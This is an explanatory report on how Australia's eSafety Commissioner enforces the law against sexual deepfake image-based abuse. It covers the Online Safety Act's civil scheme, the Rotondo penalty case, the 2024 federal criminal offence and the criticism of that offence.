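# Julie Inman Grant's enforcement against deepfake image-based abuse in Australia

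## What can eSafety do when someone posts a sexual deepfake?

Julie Inman Grant has been Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the head of the national online safety regulator, since January 2017. Her office, eSafety, takes complaints about cyberbullying of children, cyber abuse of adults, illegal or restricted content, and image-based abuse. Image-based abuse means creating, sharing or threatening to share an intimate image of someone without their consent. The image may be a real photograph or a deepfake, which is an image or video digitally made or altered to convincingly show a real person in something that never happened.

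Making a sexual deepfake takes little skill. Someone can take an ordinary photograph from the internet and upload it to a nudify service, an app or website that uses AI to turn it into a fake nude image. In a submission to a Senate inquiry, eSafety (2024) cited a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, in which 3.7% of the Australian respondents reported having been victims of "deepfake pornography" since the age of 18.

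eSafety's powers come from the Online Safety Act 2021, a federal law. Under it the Commissioner can order people and companies to take an intimate image down, can tell the person who posted it what to do so that it does not happen again, and can ask a court to impose a financial penalty. She cannot send anyone to prison.

### How the office came to handle these images

When Inman Grant took office, this kind of abuse was commonly called "revenge porn". According to eSafety's submission, one of her first priorities was to replace that term with "image-based abuse", because she thought the older phrase blamed the victim. The law firm Stacklaw's page *Tough new laws against image based abuse* quotes her asking, "Revenge for what?" The objection fits deepfakes especially well, because the person in the picture may never have met whoever made it, and may never have taken an intimate photograph.

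eSafety opened a national portal for reporting image-based abuse in October 2017. Parliament put legal powers behind it the following year. Under the Federal Register of Legislation's *Enhancing Online Safety (Non-consensual Sharing of Intimate Images) Act 2018* (2018), a person who posted an intimate image, or threatened to, became liable to a civil penalty, a sum that a court orders someone to pay to the Commonwealth for breaking a regulatory law, without a criminal conviction.

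In January 2020 the office published a position statement on deepfakes, covering how people make them, the harm they do and how to spot them. Inman Grant later told the Senate inquiry, in remarks eSafety published as *Addressing deepfake image-based abuse*, that this early work was the reason all of her office's complaints schemes cover synthetic material. That may slightly overstate the influence of the 2020 work on the intimate-images scheme. The government's explanatory memorandum for the 2021 bill, on the Federal Register of Legislation, lists that scheme among the parts of the earlier law that were working well and that the bill would "retain and replicate". The clearest change for victims was that the bill cut the time a service had to respond to a removal notice from 48 hours to 24. The new Act took effect on 23 January 2022.

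### Which images the Act covers

The word "deepfake" does no work in the legal test. What counts is whether the material is an "intimate image", which section 15 of the Act, in the text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2021), defines as a still or moving picture that "depicts, or appears to depict" a person in certain ways. These include showing the person's genital or anal area, bare or in underwear, or the breasts of a woman or of a transgender or intersex person. They also include showing someone undressed, showering, using the toilet, or engaged in a sexual act of a kind people do not ordinarily do in public. (A separate limb protects people who always wear particular religious or cultural attire in public and whom an image shows without it.)

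Section 15's definition of an intimate image covers deepfakes because it includes material that "appears to depict" a person, so a fake nude need only look like a picture of the victim. The section also makes it "immaterial whether material has been altered", so proving that the body belongs to someone else or to no one doesn't help the poster. In its guidance, eSafety interprets the definition even more broadly, counting a nude photograph of a stranger tagged with the victim's name as an intimate image of the victim. But the definition covers only images, so it excludes a sexual recording that uses a cloned voice with no image attached.

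The picture must also show the person in circumstances where an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy. This test is an odd fit for deepfakes because the event shown never took place. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025), the first civil penalty case under the Act, Justice Longbottom found that twelve deepfakes met the statutory definition. The respondent had admitted this, so the point was uncontested, but the finding makes sense only if the test applies to the scene in the picture rather than to what the victim actually did.

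Consent is a defence only if it is express, voluntary and informed, and a child cannot give it. Someone who relies on consent must first put forward some evidence of it. The Act also exempts posts made for purposes such as court proceedings, law enforcement and genuine medical or scientific work, and any post that an ordinary reasonable person would consider acceptable in the circumstances.

Section 75 prohibits a person from posting, or threatening to post, an intimate image of someone else if either of them ordinarily lives in Australia. An Australian victim can therefore complain about someone overseas, and the Act expressly extends to conduct outside the country. The ban covers social media, messaging, email, dating and gaming services, and websites and apps generally.

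Making a deepfake is not a breach. eSafety wrote in its submission that the Act "does not apply to the creation of intimate images without consent". Someone who generates a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on a laptop has not broken section 75. The survey that eSafety cited suggests this gap matters in practice. Among Australian respondents, 2.6% reported that someone had created such content of them, 1.9% that someone had posted or sent it, and 2.3% that someone had threatened to share it.

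### From complaint to court

The steps below applied when eSafety pursued Anthony Rotondo, who posted deepfakes of six people living in Australia. The Federal Court penalised him in September 2025. Parliament tightened the law in late 2026, requiring faster takedowns and raising penalties for platforms that ignore removal notices, as Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reported.

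Section 32 of the Act, as numbered on the Federal Register of Legislation (2021), sets out who may complain. (The Rotondo judgment cites section 35 for this, but that section concerns objection notices.) The person in the image can complain or authorise someone else to do so. A parent or guardian can complain for a child under 16, or for a person whose mental or physical condition leaves them unable to manage their own affairs. A complainant who does not know who posted the image only has to say so. Anyone who wants eSafety to order a service to remove cyberbullying or adult cyber abuse material must show that they have already complained to the service, but the Act has no such rule for intimate images.

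People who agreed to the posting and then changed their minds can also still lodge an objection notice under section 33, and the Commissioner can then consider ordering removal. For an objection notice, it is enough that the victim or the poster lives in Australia, or that a company hosts the image there.

**The informal request.** eSafety usually begins by asking the platform to take the image down. The Act doesn't require this step, but eSafety takes it because asking works in most cases, so few need a formal order. When someone has only threatened to post an image, there may be nothing to remove, so staff typically alert the platform to the user's behaviour, and the platform may delete the account.

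**The removal notice.** If asking fails, or if the Commissioner prefers not to ask, she can issue a removal notice, a formal written order to have the image taken down by a deadline. She has a choice of recipient:

- the provider of the service where the image appears (section 77);
- the person who posted it (section 78);
- the company that hosts it, meaning the one that stores the material (section 79).

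Inman Grant can send a removal notice to the poster, the platform or the host, in any order. When she acts on a complaint, she must first be satisfied that the victim did not consent. The recipient has 24 hours from receiving the notice, or longer if she allows it, to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the image or stop hosting it. If she decides not to send a notice, she must tell the complainant in writing.

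Section 80 requires anyone who receives a removal notice to comply to the extent they are capable of doing so. Rotondo was in breach only until his arrest on other matters, because he could not remove anything while in custody.

A removal notice deals with an image that is already online. To prevent further posts, the Commissioner can give a person who has breached section 75 a **remedial direction** under section 83, which is a written order to take specified steps to avoid another breach. The direction in the Rotondo case required him to delete every intimate image of two of the victims that he possessed or controlled, to post no more of them, and to report to eSafety on what he had done. Privately possessing a deepfake is not a breach by itself, but someone who has already posted one can be ordered to delete their private copies.

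**Warnings and infringement notices.** The Commissioner can issue a formal warning for any of these breaches. She can also send an infringement notice, which is a demand for a fixed sum without a court hearing. The sums are modest. Rotondo received two notices, for A$3,300 each. The Commissioner can also seek an injunction or accept an enforceable undertaking, which is a promise that a court can hold the person to.

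**Court.** Under section 162 the Commissioner can apply to the Federal Court, or to the lower Federal Circuit Court, for a civil penalty. The maximum for an individual is 500 penalty units for each breach, whether the breach lies in posting the image, ignoring a removal notice or defying a remedial direction. A penalty unit is the indexed dollar amount in which Australian federal law states maximum penalties, so the ceiling depends on when the breach took place:

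| Date of breach | One penalty unit | Maximum per breach |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 to December 2022 | A$222 | A$111,000 |
| January to June 2023 | A$275 | A$137,500 |
| July 2023 to early November 2024 | A$313 | A$156,500 |

Each posting is a separate breach, and so is each day that someone fails to comply with a notice or direction. Someone who ignored a removal notice for ten days in August 2023 faced a theoretical maximum of A$1,565,000, more than the maximum for posting nine separate images in the same month. Courts can impose far less than these maximums, and a judge can make a single order for a run of similar breaches. Still, because the maximum grows each day, a poster who has already missed the deadline has a strong reason to take the image down.

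### Civil liability and criminal liability

All of this is civil law. The Commissioner has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities (that it is more likely than not), although the court takes the gravity of the allegation into account. A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A person who loses a civil penalty case has to pay the penalty but does not receive a criminal conviction. The money goes to the Commonwealth, so a victim who wants compensation has to seek it separately.

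Civil and criminal penalties also have different purposes. In the Rotondo judgment, Justice Longbottom noted that criminal penalties carry ideas of retribution and rehabilitation, whereas a civil penalty is "primarily, if not wholly, protective". A civil penalty is meant to be high enough to deter the person who broke the law and anyone else who might be tempted, but no higher than deterrence requires.

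The core objective of Inman Grant's scheme, according to her office's submission, is "to alleviate harm" by removing the material and restraining people who would do more harm. She told the Senate inquiry that many victims who come to eSafety "just want the imagery taken down" and do not want to go through a criminal case. "We will not arrest our way out of these challenges," she said. She was appearing in support of a bill to strengthen the criminal law on sexual deepfakes, so her point was about priorities rather than opposition to punishment. Those priorities explain why her office treats court as the exception. A penalty judgment can take years, and the victim's most urgent need is to stop other people seeing the image.

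eSafety does pass cases to the police, when the material appears to meet a criminal threshold or there is evidence of a real threat of physical harm. It refers cases involving victims under 18 to the Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation. One rule limits how far the civil and criminal routes can overlap: a court cannot impose a civil penalty on someone already convicted of an offence for the same, or substantially the same, conduct.

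## What did the Rotondo case decide, and how was the penalty set?

eSafety sued Anthony Rotondo over twelve deepfakes he had posted on a website, and Queensland prosecutors charged him over others he had emailed to schools and a fashion event. The civil case ended on 26 September 2025, when Justice Longbottom of the Federal Court declared that he had broken the Online Safety Act and ordered him to pay A$343,500, plus the Commissioner's legal costs. Another judge had fined him A$25,000 in 2023 for contempt of court because he had disobeyed the court's orders.

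### Twelve posts and two ignored orders

Most of the facts come from a statement that Rotondo and eSafety agreed on after a mediation in September 2024. The Federal Court of Australia recorded in its penalty judgment that he made each deepfake by putting a picture he had found online through a nudify service. Between 15 November 2022 and 27 May 2023, he posted twelve of these, all moving images, to a website that collected and displayed deepfakes. They appeared to show six Australian women, all public figures, whose names the court has suppressed. He knew that none of the women had consented.

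Six of the twelve were already online when eSafety emailed him a removal notice and a remedial direction on 5 May 2023. Both documents concerned only the first two women he had targeted. He replied that evening that he was not a resident of Australia and that the notice "means nothing to me", and added, "Get an arrest warrant if you think you are right."

Two days later he posted a deepfake of a woman who had not appeared in the earlier ones. By 27 May he had posted five more, four of which showed yet another woman. He later admitted that some of his posts were retaliation against people involved in issuing the removal notice.

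eSafety sent two infringement notices on 23 May, one for each order he had ignored, and he did not pay them. He asked whether eSafety had the right person and whether it had an address for him in Australia. When staff told him they did have the right person, he sent them a link to the four newest deepfakes and asked if that was the profile they meant.

### Arrest and contempt

Rotondo lived in the Philippines, and the Commissioner took him to court only after he came to Australia on holiday. He landed in Brisbane on 10 October 2023, and the Australian Federal Police told eSafety that he was in the country. The Commissioner started proceedings on 19 October, and the next day Justice Thomas made interim orders without hearing from him. The orders required Rotondo to take down images of all six women, post no intimate images of anyone, and keep the court papers, including a schedule of the women's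 names, confidential.

eSafety served the orders by email on 25 October. The next morning Rotondo replied and copied in 49 other addresses, some of which appeared to belong to media outlets. He attached the orders, the schedule of names and deepfakes of other people, at least one of whom lived in Australia. The original images stayed up.

On 27 October the Commissioner asked the court to punish Rotondo for contempt and to have him arrested. Justice Rangiah (2023), in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 2)*, explained that the court could issue a warrant only if Rotondo was likely to leave the country. The judge found that he was, because his home was in the Philippines, he had stated on his arrival card that he did not intend to stay, and his email in May showed that he understood how hard it would be to act against him there. The court issued the warrant, and Queensland police arrested him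 the same day, though on state charges.

Rotondo admitted all three charges of contempt. Justice Derrington (2023), in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)*, fined him A$5,000 for leaving the images up, A$10,000 for emailing a new one and A$10,000 for circulating the court papers. Derrington suspected the material would have spread widely if many media outlets had not acted responsibly. Contempt can lead to prison, but courts treat that as a last resort, and Rotondo had begun to cooperate by then. From about 3 November he gave eSafety his login details and permission to use them, and its investigators removed the images. The first two had been online for almost a year. Derrington gave him credit for this but doubted he would have helped if he had been free and abroad.

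### The separate Queensland case

The state charges against Rotondo are separate from the eSafety case, though press coverage makes the two easy to confuse. The charges arose from two emails he sent on 10 September 2023, with altered pictures of students and staff from a Queensland school and of models from a fashion show. Goodenough, in *Man fined for contempt over intimate deepfake images*, listed the first charges as six obscenity counts and one of endangering property by fire.

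The charges over the emails changed before they reached a jury. InDaily Queensland's *Mum speaks out after deepfake nudes sent to prestigious school* (2026) reported that a Brisbane jury convicted him of 11 counts of stalking, five of distributing intimate images and one of distributing child exploitation material, which concerned an altered picture of a 13-year-old girl. The judge sentenced him to two years in jail in September 2026. He had already served that time on remand, according to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images*, but he stayed in custody on other charges.

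eSafety's barrister told Justice Longbottom that the matters behind the arrest were unrelated, so the bar on civil penalties after a conviction for the same conduct did not apply. The judge gave those matters neutral weight. (The judge also described Rotondo as already convicted of those matters. That is hard to square with the date of the jury's verdict, a year later, and the judgment does not identify the conviction.)

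The two cases shared some evidence. Rotondo had told police that making deepfakes was fun, compared it to having "x-ray vision glasses", and said that every woman should "live in fear of a camera". Those remarks are in the agreed facts of the civil case, and the jury in the criminal trial heard them in a recorded police interview.

### How the penalty adds up

Justice Longbottom set a separate penalty for each of the twelve posts and a single penalty for each of the two orders, which Rotondo had ignored for 175 days, from 6 May 2023 until his arrest.

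| Breach | Maximum | eSafety sought | Court imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six posts before the notice | A$692,500 | A$100,000–112,500 | A$93,500 |
| Six posts after the notice | A$825,000 | A$215,000–240,000 | A$210,000 |
| Ignoring the removal notice | A$26,323,500 | A$30,000–35,000 | A$20,000 |
| Ignoring the remedial direction | A$26,323,500 | A$30,000–35,000 | A$20,000 |
| Total | A$54,164,500 | A$400,000–450,000 | A$343,500 |

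eSafety asked for a penalty of up to A$450,000, which some news reports mistakenly gave as the maximum penalty. The maximum for the posts alone was A$1,517,500. eSafety's four itemised ranges add up to between A$375,000 and A$422,500, which does not match the overall range it asked for, and the judgment does not explain the difference.

The judge imposed penalties of A$15,000 for each of five early posts and A$18,500 for a sixth, made in March 2023. The judge gave no reason for the difference, but the penalty unit had risen in January 2023, and both sums are about 13.5% of the maximum at the time. The penalty for each of the six later posts was A$35,000, about 25% of the maximum.

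The penalties for the ignored orders were a far smaller share of the maximum the Act allowed, because that maximum grew each day Rotondo disobeyed. They come to about A$114 a day for each order, so ignoring the removal notice for nearly six months cost him less than posting one more deepfake. On these figures, the daily increase in the maximum gives a poster much less reason to comply than it appears to in the Act.

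eSafety had not asked for anything close to the maximum. It proposed treating the 175 days of disobedience to each order as one course of conduct, and the judge agreed, partly to avoid an oppressive result. eSafety also built two discounts into its overall figure. One was 20% for cooperation. The other was 50% under the totality principle, by which a judge checks that many separate penalties do not add up to something excessive. After fixing the individual sums, Justice Longbottom considered the total and left it as it was.

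### Why the judge chose these figures

The judge had to weigh the seriousness of the breaches, the harm, the circumstances, any earlier findings against Rotondo and anything else relevant. Australian courts call this an "intuitive synthesis", in which a judge reaches one overall judgment instead of adding or subtracting a set amount for each factor. The judge's reasons therefore show which factors raised or lowered the penalty, but seldom by how much.

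Rotondo's conduct after 5 May 2023 had the clearest effect on the penalty figures. The remedial direction had told him plainly that posting intimate images without consent broke section 75, but he kept posting, in some cases as retaliation. Justice Longbottom found that he had made all six later posts "in deliberate defiance of the Act". His earlier posts were also deliberate, but by May he could no longer say that he did not know the law, and the penalty more than doubled.

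The court had appointed an amicus curiae, a lawyer who assists the court without representing either side. The amicus argued for treating the twelve breaches as one course of conduct, with a single order, because Rotondo had put similar images on the same website. A single order for similar breaches keeps a person from paying several times for what is really one wrong. eSafety answered that he had posted the images on different dates and that each caused its own distress.

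The judge accepted that the posts formed a series but declined to combine them. A single order would have obscured the difference between the posts before the notice and the more serious ones after it. Rotondo made a similar argument at his criminal sentencing, where InDaily Queensland quoted him as saying, "Two emails are two actions, not 17 actions."

Rotondo argued that the images were not defamatory, and that the women would have to win defamation cases before the court could penalise him. He also stressed that he had used a pornography site, not social media. These arguments failed. Section 75 prohibits posting an intimate image without consent, whether or not it harms the person's reputation, which is what defamation law protects. The section's maximum penalty is the same for social media and other websites.

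eSafety argued that the need to deter others was greater because this was the first civil penalty case under the Act. Justice Longbottom rejected the argument to the extent that it implied a new kind of case deserves a higher penalty. The judge saw no link between deterring others and whether a case was the first.

Rotondo said at the hearing that he had "no capacity whatsoever to pay any penalty". He filed no evidence of this, and eSafety did not respond to the claim. The judge accepted only that he was not well resourced, but gave weight to the amicus's warning that the sum eSafety wanted might be oppressive. This probably helps explain why the total penalty was A$56,500 below the bottom of eSafety's range.

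eSafety submitted that the images would probably never have come down without Rotondo's help, and that this cooperation should count significantly in his favour. The judge agreed. Rotondo's admissions had also made the hearing shorter and simpler. eSafety's concession was awkward for a regulator, because a removal notice, two infringement notices and a court order had all failed to get the images removed. They were finally taken down using his password.

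The unpaid infringement notices neither raised nor lowered the penalty, because nobody told the court whether eSafety still intended to enforce them. eSafety also asked for a fixed sum for its legal costs but had not filed the evidence to support one, so the judge ordered Rotondo to pay an amount to be assessed later.

### McGlynn's evidence and the question of harm

eSafety's expert witness was Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University in England with more than 30 years' experience of research and policy work on violence against women and girls. McGlynn's evidence was that the harm of a sexual deepfake comes from people sharing and viewing it, and not only from misleading them about whether it is real. Victims experience such images as real even when they are plainly fake. McGlynn called the harm "highly gendered", because the vast majority of people shown are women or girls, and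 said that a whole financial and technical system had grown up around making and distributing the images. On deterrence, the evidence was that people may be less likely to commit this abuse if they know it is unlawful and expect punishment.

Justice Longbottom ruled that part of McGlynn's report was inadmissible because it dealt with psychosocial harm to individuals, a field in which eSafety conceded McGlynn had no specialised knowledge. This left limited evidence of harm, as none of the six women had given evidence about the effect on them. The judge did have their original complaints to eSafety. One had written that she felt "violated, vulnerable and completely without agency", although the video was clearly fake. The judge relied on this, the nature of the images, Rotondo's admissions and the rest of McGlynn's evidence to conclude that the posts were likely to have caused hurt and distress.

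McGlynn (2025), in *Prof McGlynn's Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia*, wrote that the judge relied on her expert evidence for several key findings, including that civil penalties can deter and that deepfakes do as much harm as authentic images. This somewhat overstates the judge's reasons. On deterrence, Justice Longbottom accepted that the penalty had to be large enough to send a message, but did not find that a penalty of this size would stop anyone. On harm, the judge noted that one woman's complaint matched McGlynn's view.

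### Why the judge withheld the website's name

Shortly before giving judgment, Justice Longbottom asked whether the website's name should appear in the declarations. eSafety and the amicus saw no need to remove it, and Rotondo made no submission. The judge removed it anyway. The declarations could record the court's disapproval without the name, and publishing it would have shown the public where to post such images, contrary to the Act's purpose of improving online safety.

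The benefit was probably small. Both 2023 judgments had already named the site, and eSafety named it in its statement on the result, adding that the site had since shut down.

### What the case leaves untested

Rotondo admitted liability and had no lawyer, despite attempts to find him one who would act for free. The amicus made written submissions but could not attend the hearing on 26 May 2025, so only eSafety had counsel in court. Justice Longbottom checked independently that the agreed facts amounted to breaches of each section. But nobody argued the other side on the harder legal questions, such as how to apply a test about privacy to a scene that never took place, or what counts as giving a notice by email to someone overseas. A future respondent with a lawyer could still contest both.

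The amicus challenged eSafety on whether to combine the posts when setting the penalty and on whether the total would be oppressive, and the judge took up part of that challenge. Because the penalty was tested more thoroughly than the reading of the Act, later courts will probably find the case more useful for its reasoning on penalties.

The case also shows little about how eSafety could enforce the Act against someone who stays abroad. The Act covered what Rotondo posted from the Philippines, but he ignored every notice he received there and began to cooperate only after he had flown to Queensland and was in custody. eSafety said in *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* that the result "sends a strong message" to anyone who commits this kind of abuse, and that it had sought a significant penalty to reflect the seriousness of the breaches and the damage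 to the women. Someone posting from overseas could instead conclude that they should avoid travelling to Australia.

There is no public sign that Rotondo has appealed or paid. Information Age's report on his jail sentence in September 2026 mentions both the A$25,000 fine and the A$343,500 penalty, but no appeal or payment. Given his time in custody and what he told the court about his finances, the Commonwealth may never collect much of the money.

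eSafety does not appear to have brought another civil penalty case against an individual over intimate images. Its later court cases have been against large platforms, over other matters. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, Justice Wheelahan (2026) penalised the owner of the social network X for failing to report to eSafety in the form required by a notice, which had asked how the company tackled child sexual exploitation material. The penalty was A$650,000 (Newsday, 2026), less than twice what Rotondo has to pay. So (2026) reported in *eSafety takes Telegram to Federal Court over pro-terror material's presence* that eSafety sued the messaging platform in August 2026.

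## Why did Inman Grant support the 2024 criminal law, and what did it change?

In July 2024 a Senate committee examined a bill to rewrite the federal crime of sharing sexual material without consent. Federal prosecutors doubted that the existing offence covered many deepfakes. Inman Grant supported the bill, though she thought it left out the kind of abuse that victims reported to her office most often.

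### The gap in the old offence

The old section 474.17A of the Criminal Code covered only "private sexual material", which had to show a person in circumstances where a reasonable person would expect privacy. Parliament of Australia's *Key Issues*, the main chapter of the committee's report, records why the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions, the federal prosecution service, thought this was a problem. If someone put a woman's face from a public photograph on a publicly available pornographic video, the deepfake would generally fall outside the offence, however explicit it was. Only the face would be hers, and she could not expect privacy for a face she had already shown in public.

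Prosecutors thought the old law would still cover a deepfake made from a private image, such as one taken secretly or one the victim had sent to a partner. The victim's protection therefore depended on the source image, and was weakest against nudify services, which need only an ordinary photograph.

The civil definition of an intimate image also includes a privacy test, but it expressly covers altered images, so the prosecutors' reasoning may not apply to it.

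### What the Act made a crime

The government had promised the change after a May 2024 meeting of federal and state leaders on gender-based violence. The *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* took effect on 3 September that year. It applies to material people share after that date, even if it was made earlier.

A person commits the basic offence by using a carriage service, such as a phone network or the internet, to transmit sexual material of someone who is, or appears to be, an adult. The sender must know that the person shown does not consent, or be reckless about it, which includes not considering whether they consent. The maximum penalty is six years in prison. "Transmit" includes publishing, advertising and promoting, so people who pass on a deepfake that somebody else made can be guilty.

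The material must show, or appear to show, the person in a sexual pose or activity, their sexual organs or anal region, or a woman's breasts. The offence applies whether or not technology created or altered the material, and the prosecution no longer has to prove that anyone expected privacy. A note in the Act gives audio as an example of material, so the offence may cover a sexual recording in a cloned voice, which eSafety's civil scheme does not cover.

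The maximum sentence rises to seven years if the person who shared the material also created or altered it. It also rises to seven years if courts had already made three or more civil penalty orders against that person, either for posting or threatening to post intimate images or for ignoring removal notices about adult cyber abuse, but orders for ignoring a removal notice about an intimate image do not count.

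The exceptions largely match those in the Online Safety Act, including the one for sharing that a reasonable person would consider acceptable. Whether sharing is acceptable depends on factors such as the content, the relationship between the two people and the effect on the victim's privacy. A defendant who relies on an exception has to point to some evidence for it.

### Inman Grant's case for the law

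In her *Senate Standing Committee Opening Statement*, Inman Grant told senators that making this conduct a crime was "entirely appropriate" because it would deter offenders and express "our collective moral repugnance". eSafety added in its written submission that the law would give victims more choice. Someone who only wanted an image removed could still go to eSafety, while someone who wanted the offender punished would have a clearer offence to report to police.

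She also told the committee that many American technology companies "will not act unless it is strictly illegal", and described image-based abuse as "lawful but awful". The second phrase was imprecise, since posting an intimate image without consent had been a civil breach since 2018. But posting an intimate deepfake had not clearly been a federal crime, and she may have meant that companies take crimes more seriously.

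The Australian Federal Police Association gave a practical reason for the law that Inman Grant did not mention. It said that an offender with a low income and few assets was "effectively impervious to civil proceedings". Rotondo later told the Federal Court that he could not pay any penalty, which is the difficulty the association had described.

It is harder to say how much the law would deter offenders, and her statement offered no evidence on this. She did not present the law as a complete answer. She warned that "we will not arrest our way out" and told senators that Australia could not "simply regulate our way out". Her office asked for a public education campaign and training to help police and courts avoid retraumatising victims. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response to Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs inquiry*, the government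 issued a fact sheet for police nine days after the Act began.

### The 550% figure

Inman Grant opened her statement by telling senators that explicit deepfakes had increased "as much as 550 per cent year on year since 2019". Her office's submission, dated the same day, instead cites a study that found a 550% increase in deepfake videos between 2019 and 2023. A footnote in the submission identifies the study as *2023 State of Deepfakes* by Home Security Heroes.

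An increase of 550% over the whole period means 6.5 times as many videos, or growth of about 60% a year. An increase of 550% every year for four years would multiply the number by 6.5 each year, giving about 1,800 times as many. The submission's version is almost certainly right because it gives a source and a period, and "year on year" looks like a slip. She also said "explicit deepfakes", while the submission referred to deepfake videos in general.

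The committee repeated her version in its report. In the same paragraph, it quoted a claim that deepfakes double every six months, which would mean 256 times as many after four years, but it did not mention that the two rates disagree. Even the smaller increase would have supported her argument that the problem was growing quickly, although that increase is in videos online, not victims in Australia.

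### What she thought the bill missed

Her main reservation was that the bill did not cover threats. Sexual extortion is blackmail in which someone threatens to share a sexual image unless the victim gives in to their demands, and it was the form of image-based abuse that people reported most to eSafety. In the nine months to March 2024, about 55% of reports concerned threats to share an image. Only about 3% were sexual extortion cases in which someone had posted the material. Men and boys made 68% of all reports, largely because of sexual extortion. (These figures cover real images as well as deepfakes.)

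Federal prosecutors could already charge some threats under section 474.17, which prohibits using a carriage service to menace or harass someone. That section could cover a threat made by phone or online, but not one made face to face.

eSafety's submission also questioned a sentence in the bill's explanatory memorandum, which stated that an image must "reasonably or closely resemble" the victim. Its staff often saw close-up pictures of a stranger's body posted with the victim's name or an ordinary photograph of the victim's face. Such a picture might not resemble the victim at all, but viewers would believe it was them. The resemblance wording is not in the Act, which requires only that the material "appears to depict" the person. A court could still consult the memorandum, so the point remains open.

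Inman Grant supported the aggravated offence for people with three civil penalty orders but expected it to apply only in "rare and serious circumstances". Her office got images removed informally in more than 80% of cases, and she told senators that, to her knowledge, nobody had offended more than three times. At the time, eSafety had only one civil penalty case before the courts, against Rotondo. The judge later set a separate penalty for each of Rotondo's twelve posts. If each penalty counts as a separate order, one case could meet the three-order threshold, though no court seems to have decided this.

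On one point she preferred the bill to her own Act. The submission called it sensible that the new offence did not depend on an expectation of privacy. The two laws compare as follows:

| | Online Safety Act (civil) | Criminal Code since September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posting without consent | Covered | Covered |
| Threatening to post | Covered | Not covered by the new offence, but may be menacing or harassing |
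| Creating and keeping a deepfake | Not covered | Not covered |
| Creating and sharing a deepfake | Covered as posting | Covered, with a higher maximum |
| Expectation of privacy | Required | Not required |
| Age of the person shown | Any age | Adults; separate offences cover child abuse material |

### Critics who thought the law went too far

The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, argued that the offence was broad enough to catch innocuous conduct and left too much to the discretion of police and prosecutors. It wanted the prosecution to be required to prove that the sharing breached community standards, as in Victoria. Under the bill, community standards are considered only if the defendant raises them as an exception. The Attorney-General's Department replied that the exceptions kept the offence proportionate and protected socially acceptable sharing. That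 reply is a better answer to concerns about the outcome of a trial than to the Law Council's concern about discretion over whom to charge.

The Law Council also objected to the penalties. State and territory offences carried maximums of around three years, so two people who did the same thing could face very different sentences depending on which law police used. The Law Council also considered recklessness too low a bar for a crime punishable by six or seven years in prison. The Australian Human Rights Commission thought the penalties reflected the severe harm, and the committee agreed.

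The law professor Jonathan Clough pointed out a more technical problem. The prosecution must prove that the sender knew of, or was reckless about, the lack of consent, but need not separately prove that the victim did not consent. Under a literal reading, someone who never thought about consent could be guilty even if the other person would have testified that they had agreed. Clough also wanted the law to define consent. The department preferred to rely on the word's ordinary meaning of free and voluntary agreement, partly because the Law Reform Commission was already examining consent. Parliament passed the offence without either change. The civil scheme, by contrast, requires consent to be express, voluntary and informed.

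The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties and Scarlet Alliance, which represents sex workers, criticised the bill as a "reactive policy" that punished offenders instead of preventing abuse or helping victims. They called the penalties excessive and noted that states already had laws against sharing intimate images. The department answered that the federal offence would complement those laws and that state police could use it too. The Human Rights Commission considered the state laws an inconsistent "patchwork". On prevention, the government pointed to an A$83.5 million programme of consent and respectful relationships education in schools. Inman Grant's call for education suggests that she agreed with the two groups about prevention, though she supported the bill.

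Several witnesses worried that children could be prosecuted. The age of criminal responsibility under federal law is 10, so a student who shares a sexual deepfake of a teacher could be charged with the new offence. A deepfake of a classmate under 18 would come under the child abuse material laws instead. The Law Council wanted any prosecution of a child under 16 to need the Director of Public Prosecutions' approval, and wanted police to be able to give cautions. The Australian Federal Police said it had never charged anyone under 18 under the existing law, and prosecutors said that senior staff decided such cases. Both were describing their practice, and the Act does not include an approval requirement.

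Senator Scarr, a committee member, suggested keeping more of the old offence and fixing only the problem prosecutors had identified. The government noted the suggestion but did not adopt it.

### Survivors and others who wanted more

Noelle Martin, a survivor of deepfake abuse who had campaigned against it for years, doubted that the offence requiring three civil orders would work. It depended on the Commissioner going to court, which she had rarely done. Sexual Assault Services Victoria and the Human Rights Commission wanted one order to be enough. Queensland police added that civil orders do not appear on interstate criminal history checks, so officers might not know that an offender had any.

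The department defended the number three by saying that the old law used it and that it showed a continuing pattern of behaviour. The committee had some sympathy with the critics and recommended a review after two years. The Attorney-General's Department recorded that the government agreed to the review, making it due from September 2026.

The more serious complaint was that federal law still allowed people to make deepfakes if they never shared them. Clare McGlynn, later eSafety's expert witness against Rotondo, and Rüya Tuna Toparlak called creation the "new voyeurism". Many places punish secret filming even if the victim never learns of it and the offender never shares the footage, and McGlynn and Toparlak saw no reason to treat deepfakes differently.

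The department said that the federal parliament has limited constitutional power to create crimes, and that states usually deal with the making of such material. The lawyer Michael Bradley disagreed, arguing that making an AI image normally involves a carriage service, which federal law can regulate. The committee did not address the question of federal power. It recommended that federal and state governments work towards matching offences for creating the material and for threats made offline, and the government accepted this recommendation.

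New South Wales has since introduced its own offences, which took effect on 16 February 2026. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Deepfake Image and Audio-Based Intimate Image Offences in New South Wales* explains that they cover altering images or audio, or using a simulated person, to create intimate material. Mondaq's *AI sexual deepfake images and audio laws offences and penalties* notes that they do not require the use of a carriage service, such as the phone or internet. Making a fake nude in the state may therefore be a crime even if the maker never shares it.

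South Australia passed its own law in 2024. Bonaros, the state MP who introduced it, describes it in *Crushing Deepfake Abuse with the Full Weight of the Law* as criminalising "the creation and distribution" of deepfake invasive images. It is unclear from this description whether creating such an image without distributing it is an offence.

### The first conviction

William Yeates, an 18-year-old from Adelaide, began offending in October 2024, a month after the federal Act took effect. He took pictures from a young woman's social media account, including her school graduation photograph, turned them into sexual images and videos, and posted them with offensive captions on X and another site. Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026) reported that the offences continued until February 2025, and that his victim told the court, "These images of me were fake, but the impact they had is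 painfully real."

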